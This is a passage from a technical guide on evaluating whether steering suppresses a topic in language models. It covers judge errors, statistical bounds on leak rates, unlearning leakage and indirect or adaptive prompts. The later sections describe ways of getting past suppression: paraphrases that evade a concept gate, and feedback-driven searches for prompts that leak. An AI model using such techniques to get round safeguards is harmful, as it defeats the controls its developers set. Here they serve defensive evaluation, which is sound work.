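| Judge | Harmful responses missed (of 48) | Harmless responses flagged (of 992) | Rate the judge would report |
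|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o with written criteria, yes or no | 9 | 8 | 4.5% |

The phrase search counts any response as harmful unless it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry". The next three are classifiers for unsafe text, and the last is a general language model instructed to judge responses.

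OpenAI Moderation's rate was within one percentage point of the human rate, but it found only 13 of the 48 harmful responses. Its 45 false alarms nearly offset its 35 misses in the total. Many of the false alarms were refusals that mentioned the subject of the request, like the refusal that names apple trees. Wan and colleagues also tried a toxicity classifier. It flagged three responses, a rate of 0.3%, and none of them was among the 48 harmful ones, since harmful instructions often contain no toxic language.

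These error counts depend on one person's labels, and that person could not check every factual claim in the responses. The counts still show that a judge's reported rate gives little information about its accuracy on individual responses.

Other judges err mostly in one direction. In a check of 500 responses for *SARSteer* (2025), a steering method for models that take audio input, the judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe responses but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones because of superficial cues about their subject. The paper therefore treats its attack success rates as upper bounds. That is reasonable for this judge but would be wrong for the HarmBench classifier in the table, which missed far more responses than it wrongly flagged.

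Error rates can also change with the model under test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels on sets in which half the responses were harmful. On plain harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for a Llama model to 58% for a Gemma model. The paper concludes that judges do little better than a coin flip. However, people labelled only responses that another judge had flagged, which left out the many obvious refusals that judges get right, so accuracy over all responses would probably be higher. The experiment also cannot show how many harmful responses judges miss overall.

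### Correcting the leak rate

A developer who knows how often the judge errs can correct for it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula from 1978 that takes two properties of the judge. Its sensitivity s is the share of real leaks that it flags, and its false-positive rate f is the share of clean responses that it flags. If the true leak rate is θ, the judge will on average flag a share p of all responses:

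p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for the true rate gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

The correction requires s to be larger than f, which means that the judge must flag leaks more often than clean responses.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses mention apple trees, a true leak rate of 2%. The table shows the correction for two hypothetical judges with error rates close to those of the phrase search and the HarmBench classifier. The counts are averages, so they may not be whole numbers.

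| | High-sensitivity judge | Low-sensitivity judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity s | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| False-positive rate f | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| Leaks flagged (of 20) | 17 | 11.2 |
| Clean responses flagged (of 980) | 29.4 | 5.9 |
| Observed leak rate p | 4.64% | 1.71% |
| Corrected leak rate | (0.0464 − 0.03) / 0.82 = 2% | (0.0171 − 0.006) / 0.554 = 2% |

Without the correction, the same system would seem to leak almost three times as often under one judge as under the other. The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below f / (f + 1 − s), where f is the judge's false-positive rate and s is its sensitivity, and too low when the true rate is above it. This threshold is about 17% for the high-sensitivity judge and 1.3% for the low-sensitivity one, so at a true rate of 2% the observed rate is too high under the first and too low under the second.

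*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the observed rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful responses the judge missed. In the example it would give 1.7% for one judge and 1.1% for the other, both below the true 2%.

The developer has to estimate s and f from a calibration set, which is a sample of responses that people have labelled. With n tested responses, m₀ labelled clean responses and m₁ labelled leaks, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

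Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

When leaks are rare, θ² is tiny, so errors in estimating the false-positive rate matter much more than errors in estimating sensitivity. For the high-sensitivity judge, with 200 labelled responses of each kind, the 95% interval around the corrected 2% runs from 0 to about 5%, without the small-sample adjustment that Lee and colleagues add. With 2,000 labelled clean responses instead of 200, it narrows to between about 0.2% and 3.8%. If the judge flags fewer responses than expected from its false-positive rate alone, the formula gives a negative number. Lee and colleagues set such values to zero, but some responses may still have leaked.

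The correction also assumes that the judge errs as often on the test responses as on the calibration set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises researchers to justify any calibration set shared between models. Steering can change how a model writes, so the labelled responses should come from the steered system. If steering suppresses the topic well, that system may produce too few leaks to measure the judge's sensitivity. The developer could then collect more leaks from the same model under weaker steering and say so in the report.

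### Why one combined score is not enough

Some studies combine several scores instead of reporting a leak rate. The RePS experiments, for example, used the harmonic mean of scores for absence of the concept, instruction following and fluency. Even with a perfect judge, two very different systems can have the same harmonic mean.

| System | Absence of the topic | Instruction following | Fluency | Harmonic mean |
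|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 / (0.5 + 2 + 0.5) = 1.0 |
| Leaky | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 / (2 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.0 |

Here each component is the average of the judge's scores of 0, 1 or 2 across many responses. The unhelpful system has an average absence score of 2, so every response must have scored 2 and the system never leaks. The leaky system's average is 0.5, which means at most a quarter of its responses scored 2 and the topic appears, at least in part, in three quarters or more of them.

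*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines the scores separately for each response, but this doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the unhelpful system and the leaky system each write four fluent responses. The unhelpful system answers one question and ignores three, while the leaky system avoids the topic once and discusses it fully three times. Both get a 2 and three zeros, for an average of 0.5.

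Yang and colleagues also publish the component scores. Across 23 methods on two models, no steering method expressed a concept more strongly than a written prompt without also causing more side effects. A suppression test should likewise report the leak rate, usefulness and fluency separately, so readers can see whether the system avoids the topic by giving poor answers.

### Broken text and lost abilities

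If strong steering makes a model repeat one meaningless word, a judge looking for apple trees counts the response as clean. A developer could reach a leak rate of zero this way without suppressing the topic in any useful sense.

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) found this kind of damage when they steered models that were summarising texts. On news articles, the smallest Llama model had an average topic score of 0.14 with a neutral prompt and 0.13 with a prompt that discouraged the topic. Steering with a factor of −2 lowered it to 0.02. Factors beyond 2 in either direction badly damaged the summaries. The models first invented facts that suited the steering direction, then repeated words associated with it. Damage can lower the topic score even when the model is steered towards the topic, as happened when the researchers steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama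 model with a factor of 5.

One remedy is to give the judge a separate label for broken text. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) sorts responses into normal, concept-related and corrupted, and its judge matched a human annotator on 94% of a small sample. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* also has a label for over-steered responses. Suppose 5 of 100 responses mention apple trees, 60 are gibberish, and 35 are readable and don't mention apple trees. The leak rate is 5% of all responses but 12.5% of the readable ones, and a report should give both figures.

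Judges tend to be less reliable on quality than on topic. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), a judge agreed with people about topic on 97 of 100 texts but about fluency on only 73. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found acceptable agreement on fluency but weaker agreement on instruction following. For 176 of 1,200 texts, the judge rated the link between instruction and response as strong when people rated it as weak. A developer who relies on such a judge could overestimate how useful the model remains after steering.

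The developer can also test unrelated abilities by giving the model arithmetic or general-knowledge questions with the steering on and then off. If steering lowers the leak rate but leaves these scores about the same, general damage is unlikely to explain the clean responses. Yang and colleagues make this comparison for language understanding, knowledge and mathematics. Some standard tests are multiple-choice, so the developer should also include questions that require written answers.

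A single unrelated ability isn't enough, as Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, found. They steered three models to change harmfulness, hallucination or bias, then measured everything they had not meant to change. Their entanglement score is the root mean square of the changes across the other datasets:

Entanglement = √[(1/N) Σ (steered score − unsteered score)²]

Squaring the changes stops an improvement on one dataset from cancelling a loss on another. Average entanglement stayed below 2% for reasoning but exceeded 10% for the most affected category on one Llama model. Social behaviours, such as flattering the user, were among the most affected. A test of reasoning alone would have missed most of these effects. When the suppressed topic is apple trees, the developer should also ask the model about pears, baking and garden design, where suppression could easily remove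 too much.

### When the subject matter gives the concept away

Damage to neighbouring subjects may be partly unavoidable, because they can carry information about the topic. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) measured this for toxicity. Its method is for concepts that projecting out a direction doesn't fully remove. An encoder turns an activation into a shorter code, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from that code and a label, such as "toxic". Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and any statistical dependence between the code and the label. Since the decoder receives the label separately, the code can leave it out. To steer, the researchers decode with a different label, such as "non-toxic".

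Replacing every activation with the decoded one ruined the text. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is to the unmodified model, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Decoding without changing the label damaged the text in the same way, so the cause was poor reconstruction rather than steering. A version with a larger code produced usable text and lowered average toxicity from 0.163 to 0.050. The same version without steering lowered it only to 0.145, so most of the reduction came from steering.

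For their main test, Simai and colleagues kept the original activation and added only the difference between the two decodings, multiplied by a strength β:

h′ = h + β[d(e(h), c′) − d(e(h), c)]

They reported toxicity, perplexity and topicality separately. Topicality measures how similar the continuation is to the prompt.

| Strength β | Toxicity | Perplexity | Topicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.163 | 3.44 | 0.387 |
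| 1 | 0.074 | 3.81 | 0.352 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 4.77 | 0.303 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 6.86 | 0.263 |

As toxicity fell, the continuations moved further from the subject of the prompt. To see how closely the two were linked, the researchers sorted the prompts into 20 groups by subject and predicted toxicity from the group alone. The prediction was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A method that leaves these subjects intact can't bring the accuracy below 71.4%, because the subject still helps predict toxicity. This limit depends on the grouping, and finer groups might predict toxicity better.

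Apple trees pose the same difficulty. A reader can infer the topic from a conversation about cider, orchards and autumn baking even if the model never names it. If the developer counts every such clue as a leak, they can reach zero leaks only by suppressing those subjects as well.

A result near the limit doesn't prove the concept is gone, either. After steering with an older method called MiMiC, a newly trained classifier could still detect toxicity from the activations with 71.3% accuracy. When Simai and colleagues mathematically reversed MiMiC's change, accuracy rose to 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for untouched activations.

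### Response length and hardware

The measured leak rate depends on how much of each response is scored. Simai and colleagues scored only the first 20 tokens of each continuation, roughly 15 words of English, while Braun and colleagues allowed 50, 150 or 300 tokens, depending on the type of text. If apple trees appear within 20 tokens in 2 of 100 responses, within 150 tokens in 5 and within 300 tokens in 9, the same system has a measured leak rate of 2%, 5% or 9%. The judge may also process only part of the text. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, the HarmBench classifier used only the first 1,500 characters. Short limits can also hide damage if the model starts repeating itself after the cutoff. It is safer to let responses finish, give the judge the whole text and record where the topic first appears.

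The type of GPU can change a model's responses even with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring token. When Simai and colleagues ran the unmodified model on two types of GPU, 232 of 1,000 continuations differed. Small differences in rounding can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens, after which the rest of the text may diverge. A changed continuation need not be more or less toxic, but when a test finds only a few leaks, a handful of changed responses could noticeably alter the leak rate. Simai and colleagues therefore compared generation results only within a single run on one GPU. Developers should do the same when they compare leak rates with and without steering.

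## What a low leak rate says about untested prompts

Suppose a developer steers a model to suppress the topic of apple trees, then sends it 1,000 prompts. A reliable judge reads one full response to each prompt and finds no mention of apple trees. The developer wants to know how often the topic will leak when users later send other prompts. This result puts an upper limit on that rate if the test prompts are independent of one another and come from the same source as the later ones. Adversarial prompt sets often meet neither condition.

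### The bound for zero leaks

Let p be the probability that a prompt drawn at random from the source leaks. One prompt comes back clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent prompts all come back clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest leak rate that a clean test leaves open is the one that would still give a clean test 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

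p ≈ 3/n

A test of 100 prompts with no leaks is therefore consistent with a leak rate of up to 3%, and a test of 1,000 with no leaks is consistent with a rate of up to 0.3%. The bound rises if some prompts produce leaks. The Clopper–Pearson method, which is standard for binomial counts, gives an upper bound of about 0.47% for one leak in 1,000 prompts and 0.63% for two. The bound also rises if the judge misses leaks, and doubles if it misses half of them.

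The more familiar formula for a confidence interval, p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n], where p is the observed leak rate and n is the number of prompts, doesn't work when there are no leaks. The margin of error is then zero for any number of prompts, so a test of ten would look as conclusive as a test of ten thousand.

A leak rate of 0.3% would produce about 3,000 leaks in a million prompts. At that rate, a second test of 1,000 prompts would have a 95% chance of finding at least one leak.

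The bound applies to further prompts generated by the same process. For a prompt set like the one in the RePS experiments, a clean result would cover more AlpacaEval instructions rewritten with the same template. It wouldn't cover crossword clues or a gardener's questions to a chatbot unless the process produced such prompts as often as people send them.

### Many prompts from a few templates

Prompts made from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so rewordings of one request are not independent tries.

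Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people in each household. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites the correction that the survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed, called the design effect:

DEFF = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of prompts per template, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same template. It is 0 if the prompts are independent and 1 if either all the prompts from a template leak or none do. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information.

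With 1,000 prompts spread evenly over 20 templates, the number of prompts per template, m, is 50. If the correlation between results from the same template, ρ, is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 49 = 25.5, and the 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 39 independent ones. If no prompt leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate rises from 0.3% to 3/39, or about 7.7%.

| Prompts | Templates | ρ | Equivalent independent prompts | Bound for zero leaks |
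|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.1 | 169 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.5 | 39 | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.5 | 40 | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.5 | 333 | 0.9% |

Writing ten times as many prompts from the same 20 templates barely changes the bound, but spreading the original 1,000 prompts over 200 templates lowers it to 0.9%. These figures are approximate, because Kish's formula describes the variance of an average and the 3/n shortcut slightly overestimates the bound when n is small.

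The developer also can't estimate ρ from a test with no leaks, because every template gives the same result. They could run the same prompts under weaker steering, where some leak, and estimate the correlation from those results. The correlation may differ at full strength, so a cautious report would also give the bound for ρ = 1, which counts each template as a single observation.

Clustering makes the margin of error hard to estimate even when some prompts leak. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the usual confidence intervals fail on small simulated tests with clustered questions, such as several questions about one reading passage. *GYROval* notes that the common corrections for clustering give margins of error that are too narrow when there are fewer than about 50 clusters, as in a set with 20 templates.

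### Sending the same prompt again

Because chatbots usually sample their words, the same prompt can leak on a later try. If a prompt leaks with probability q, the chance of at least one leak in k responses is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each response has a probability q = 0.1% of leaking the topic, a single response will almost never leak it. Over 1,000 responses, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

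A test with one response per prompt can't show how leaks are spread across prompts. For example, two systems could both have an average leak rate of 0.3%. In one, every prompt leaks 0.3% of the time. In the other, three prompts in every 1,000 always leak and the rest never do. Both give the same expected number of leaks in the test. But a user who sends one ordinary prompt 1,000 times has a 95% chance of seeing apple trees in the first system and only a 0.3% chance in the second, where the prompt would have to be one of those that always leak.

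To tell these systems apart, the developer needs several responses to each prompt, but those responses don't count as extra prompts. *GYROval* quotes Miller, who wrote a guide to error bars for language-model tests, as warning that pooling repeated answers wrongly treats them as independent. Miller advises averaging the results for each question first, then calculating the error from those averages.

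Researchers have measured the effect of repeated sampling mainly in unlearned models. The standard tests for these models used greedy decoding, which shows only one of the many responses a model could give. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) sampled many responses to each prompt and applied the Clopper–Pearson bound to the number of leaks.

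One of their tests used a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained the keyword for the question. With greedy decoding, the model seemed to have forgotten the books, but sampling produced correct answers. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the leak probability was above 10%. Those questions didn't necessarily leak more than 10% of the time, because an upper bound allows for chance in the sampling. The correct answers are clearer evidence that greedy decoding had missed leaks.

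In another test, they sampled 1,024 responses to one question from TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors. Pairs of unlearning methods with the same score under greedy decoding had very different spreads of sampled answers.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how leakage grows as someone keeps asking. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing response among k. When the judge gives only 0 or 1, it is the probability that at least one of the k responses leaks. To estimate it, they collect n responses, count the c that leak, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k would include at least one of them:

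leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. If 2 of 200 responses mention apple trees, leak@1 is 1%. For k = 100, the formula gives 1 − (100 × 99)/(200 × 199), or about 75%. This varies less than an estimate from a single batch of 100 because it averages over every possible batch.

Reisizadeh and colleagues used 200 responses per question. In their main TOFU experiment, unlearning methods had to remove information about 20 of the 200 authors from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. A response counted as a leak if it implied the correct answer. The table gives results for the original model, a model retrained without the 20 authors, and some of the methods.

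| Model | 1 response | 16 responses | 128 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the authors | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 28.8% | 60.2% |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose RULE, a method that repeatedly samples the model during training and adds leaking responses to the material the model must forget.

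They conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. That is too strong for this experiment, because the retrained model, which was never trained on the 20 authors, still answered 62% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 tries, presumably by guessing. BLUR-NPO leaked less than the retrained model at every number of responses, so its rise from 10.9% to 55.2% isn't evidence of remaining knowledge. NPO is a better candidate for remaining knowledge, since it leaked 12 points more than the retrained model. RULE leaked far less than the retrained model, so it strongly suppresses the answers rather than removing the knowledge.

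An individual guess can look convincing. One news benchmark includes a question about the new number of a Polish bus route previously numbered 666. A model retrained without the source article gave the right number, 669, in one of 64 responses.

The number of responses per question can also change which method looks better. LoUK leaked less than half as often as BLUR-NPO when each question got one response, but more often when each got 128. Scholten and colleagues proposed training models to give less varied answers about the forgotten material, which should reduce leaks under sampling. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added that training to NPO, leakage at 128 responses was 76.4%, slightly higher than without it.

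The leak rate also depends on the sampling settings. Temperature controls how evenly the model spreads its choices over the possible tokens, while top-p limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. On TOFU, leakage stayed nearly constant as responses accumulated when top-p was 0.2, even at a high temperature, but rose when top-p was 1, even at a low temperature. A low leak rate measured at a low top-p therefore doesn't show that leakage will stay low if the developer releases the system with a higher one.

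These experiments changed the models' weights, so the percentages don't apply to steering. But steered models also sample their words, so a test with one response per prompt can miss leaks that would appear in other responses to the same prompt.

### The most leak-prone prompts

Prompts differ in how likely they are to leak, and a large service will receive some that are more likely to leak than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how bad the worst of those would be. They start by measuring each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour being studied. For suppression, this is the prompt's leak probability, which can be above zero even if the prompt never leaked in a small test.

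They then convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and look at the ten highest. Results from extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, suggest that at the top end these scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the fitted line to larger n. Under this rule, −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In the invented example below, the factor is 0.75, and the developer measures the first two rows and forecasts the others.

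| Prompts sent | −ln p for the worst prompt | Its leak probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |

A test with one response to each of the first 1,000 prompts would probably show no leaks. Even so, the forecast is that a set of 100,000 prompts will include one that leaks about once in fifty tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on a large pool of requests, written by a language model, for information on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these requests and compared each forecast with the actual worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. Across four Claude models, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.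 Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they falsely reassure the developer.

The forecasts were still rough, with an average error of 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific sentence, because a program can calculate that from the token probabilities without generating text. For apple trees, this would mean tracking a single sentence about pruning and missing all the other ways to discuss it.

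A smaller experiment by Jones and colleagues came closer to a leak test. For each of 10,000 requests, they drew 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 responses where the behaviour was rare, and searched them for a keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5, but the experiment took around a million responses. They suggest that a developer could use fewer by stopping early on prompts that are clearly not among the worst.

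They also calculated the chance that at least one prompt leaks when each gets a single response:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one leak across many prompts can be high even if no single prompt leaks often. If 100,000 prompts each have a 0.01% chance of leaking, the expected number of leaks is ten, and at least one is almost certain. Finding and blocking the worst prompt would hardly lower that chance.

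Jones and colleagues studied ordinary models rather than steered ones, so leak probabilities after steering may not follow the same straight line. A developer could check by making a forecast from part of the prompt set and comparing it with the leaks observed on the rest.

### Estimating which types are missing

A developer may also want to know whether the test has missed whole types of prompt. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing, gives a rough answer. Sort the n prompts into types and count the types that appear exactly once, N₁. The estimated probability that the next prompt belongs to a type not yet seen is

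N₁/n

To see why, suppose we remove one prompt from the sample. Its type will be missing from the rest only if that prompt was the sole example. Repeating this for each of the n prompts gives N₁ cases in which the removed prompt would have been of a new type.

Suppose the developer collects 500 real requests that touch on apple trees and sorts them into 40 types, such as pruning advice, cider recipes and crossword clues. If 15 types appear only once, the estimate is 15/500, so about 3% of further requests should be of a type that the sample lacks.

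If none of the 500 leaked, the zero-leak bound is 0.6%. That bound includes the missing types, because they come from the same source. But it only limits the average leak rate, and all the leaks it allows could come from the 3% of requests that belong to the missing types. Those requests could leak one time in five without pushing the overall rate above 0.6%.

The estimate requires prompts to be drawn independently from one source. It fails for the set of 1,000 prompts from 20 templates if each template counts as a type, because the developer chose to write 50 prompts for each. Every type therefore appears 50 times and none appears exactly once, so the formula gives zero no matter how many ways of asking the developer overlooked.

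The number of prompt types that seem to be missing also depends on how finely the developer sorts the prompts. None will seem to be missing if the only types are "question" and "instruction", but nearly all will if every difference in wording makes a new type. The developer should therefore fix the types before looking at the results and group prompts that the suppression is likely to affect in the same way.

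### Prompts from outside the source

The zero-leak bound, the forecast and the Good–Turing estimate apply only to further prompts from the same source as the sample. If that source produces only English prompts, a million clean responses give no bound on the leak rate in Polish. The Good–Turing estimate could even be zero with Polish untested, because the source never produces Polish prompts. The only way to learn how the model responds to Polish prompts is to write and test some.

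In *SHIFT*, Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) looked at one such gap, between prompts that name a concept and prompts that only imply it. SHIFT steers an image generator rather than a language model. It builds its vectors from pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they name the concept, such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style".

The strength of the steering depends partly on how similar a vector summarising the user's prompt is to one summarising the concept's name. Steering less when the two are less similar protects unrelated images, but it could also let the concept appear when a prompt describes it in different words.

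In one experiment, the researchers suppressed nudity and tested the system on I2P, a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. They searched the prompts for 133 patterns, including related terms and misspellings, and found that only 72 prompts (1.5%) mentioned nudity. A detector counted exposed body parts in the generated images.

| Prompts | Number | Detections without steering | Detections with steering | Reduction |
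|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the concept | 72 | 61 | 6 | 90.2% |
| Do not name it | 4,631 | 544 | 146 | 73.2% |

Steering worked on both groups, so its effect didn't depend only on the word. It worked less well on the indirect prompts, which accounted for 146 of the 152 remaining detections (96%). A test with only the 72 explicit prompts would have shown a 90% reduction and missed those 146 detections.

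After steering, the explicit prompts still had a higher leak rate, with about 8 detections per 100 prompts compared with about 3 for the indirect ones. The indirect prompts produced more detections in total because there were many more of them. A developer needs to know both the leak rate for each kind of prompt and the share of each kind in use, since an overall rate doesn't show the difference.

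The two reductions in this comparison are approximate because Konovalova and colleagues took the total without steering from one run and divided it between the groups in the proportions from another. The detector also counts body parts rather than images. Of the 152 remaining detections, 118 were in a category that includes feet, armpits and bellies, and some of those images might not count as leaks under a stricter definition.

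Figures for a faster version of the same image model suggest why indirect prompts are harder. When the suppressed concept was the cartoon dog Snoopy, the gate reached its maximum on every prompt that named him. For nudity, it reached its maximum on only 4.2% of I2P prompts, and its median value was about a quarter of the maximum. In one comparison on that version, turning the gate off reduced detections from 105 to 85 but also made image quality somewhat worse.

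The researchers then wrote prompts to get around the gate. They replaced "Snoopy" with three other descriptions in 80 templates and left the steering unchanged. They automatically scored how closely each image matched the name "Snoopy", with lower scores meaning better suppression.

| Wording in the prompt | Score without steering | Score with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | 28.01 | 14.38 |
| Charlie Brown's dog | 24.55 | 17.01 |
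| The Peanuts dog | 25.43 | 16.68 |
| Schulz's beagle character | 22.40 | 14.15 |

The suppression carried over to all three descriptions, though two of them ended with higher scores than the name itself. That gap may not mean much, because the descriptions were tested with only one random seed, and the name's steered average varied across nine seeds with a standard deviation of 1.52. The scores are also averages over 80 prompts, so they don't show whether a few images still clearly depicted Snoopy.

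All three descriptions refer to the comic strip, its creator or another of its characters, which probably keeps them close to "Snoopy" in the model's representation. A description of a white dog with black ears asleep on the roof of a red kennel would have been a harder test. Konovalova and colleagues say they didn't test prompts optimised against the system.

Similar gaps appear in language models after unlearning. In their position paper, Yoon and colleagues summarise several earlier studies in which paraphrased questions, questions in other languages and questions that mixed several requests often brought back content that a model had supposedly forgotten. Unlearning had changed those models' weights, so the studies don't establish how often the same would happen with steering. It is still worth testing for, because a vector built only from English texts captures what distinguishes apple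 trees in English, and the corresponding Polish activations may lie partly outside that direction.

A few prompts in another language give only a weak bound on the leak rate in that language. Suppose 950 of the developer's 1,000 prompts are in English and 50 are in Spanish, and none leaks. The overall bound is 0.3%, but the bound for Spanish alone is 3/50, or 6%. If half of the system's users write in Spanish, the overall bound applies to a mix of prompts that the system won't receive. The developer should test each language separately and give a bound for each. The same applies to paraphrases, crossword clues and other indirect requests.

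### Leaks in ordinary use

Many developers only need to know how often ordinary users will come across the suppressed topic, and a fixed sample can answer that well. If a company draws 3,000 past conversations at random, replays them with steering and finds no leaks, the bound is 0.1%. Each kind of request appears in the sample about as often as users make it, so the company doesn't have to think of every way to ask. Jones and colleagues also suggest taking test prompts from past usage or a small public trial, and they hope that past requests will represent future ones for many kinds of risk.

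However, the sample has to come from real use rather than an adversarial prompt set. Suppose an adversarial set has a leak rate of 5%, but only one ordinary prompt in 1,000 resembles anything in it. If those prompts also leak 5% of the time and the others never leak, the rate in ordinary use is 0.005%, so the adversarial figure overstates it a thousandfold. The company should also take no more than one conversation from each user, because people repeat themselves, and their prompts form clusters just as prompts built from a template do.

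Usage can change after the sample is drawn. A company that collects conversations in spring may get many questions about blossom and hardly any about cider, and its bound may not hold in October. Jones and colleagues note that a trial before release can't account for changes over time, and that people who want a particular output may adjust their requests to the model. If someone finds a wording that brings apple trees back and posts it online, a type of prompt that was missing from the sample could become common within days. The company can keep its estimate current by drawing new samples regularly, but each sample describes only the people using the system at that time.

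## Fixed prompts and prompts adapted to the suppression

If a steered model fails to write about apple trees when asked, a person who wants it to will read the response, guess what nearly worked and change the wording. The sampling bounds for a fixed set don't cover these prompts, because each new one depends on the responses to earlier ones rather than being drawn at random.

### The average and the worst case

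Let q(x) be the probability that prompt x leaks. A fixed set of n prompts estimates an average:

average = [q(x₁) + q(x₂) + … + q(xₙ)] / n

Someone searching for a leak wants the largest q(x) among all the prompts they can send. If 999 prompts never leak and one always does, the average leak rate is 0.1% and the worst case is 100%. Testing more prompts of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of the average, but may never include the prompt that always leaks.

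Searching can be much faster than sampling. Suppose apple trees appear only when a prompt combines one particular language, one format and one way of describing the fruit, with ten options for each. Only one of the 1,000 combinations elicits them, so a tester who tries combinations in random order needs about 500 attempts on average. But if the responses mention orchards once the language is right, and blossom once the format is right too, the tester can settle one choice at a time and needs at most 30 attempts.

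This advantage depends on feedback. If every failed prompt gets the same reply, the tester learns nothing from the failures and can only guess. Steering may well provide feedback, because it often weakens a topic by degrees and lets related words through.

### Searching within a budget

In adaptive elicitation, the tester keeps revising the prompt until the topic appears in a response or the budget runs out. The tester may be a person, a program or another language model. The budget can limit the number of prompts, the responses per prompt, the computing time or the hours of human work. The budget should count failed attempts and prompts the tester used while developing the search.

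A single leak rate doesn't show how many attempts the leaks took, so the developer should report how the leak rate changes with the number of attempts allowed. One way is to write 200 questions about apple trees, run a separate search for each, and record the attempt on which the topic first appears. The invented results below compare two steered systems.

| Attempts allowed per question | System A: questions that leaked | System B: questions that leaked |
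|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0% |
| 10 | 5% | 3% |
| 100 | 6% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 61% |

System B looks better with one attempt, but system A is clearly better with 100 or more. The developer should also make the same number of attempts with prompts chosen in advance, since extra attempts raise the leak rate even without adaptation. The difference between the leak rates for adapted and fixed prompts shows how much the adaptation contributed.

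A search tends to overestimate the leak rate of the prompt it selects, because it keeps whichever prompt scored highest, and some high scores are luck. If a tester tries 17 wordings on 100 questions each, and every wording has a true leak rate of 5%, the highest observed rate will average about 9%, so the tester should run the winning wording again on new questions.

### How suppression comes to fit the test

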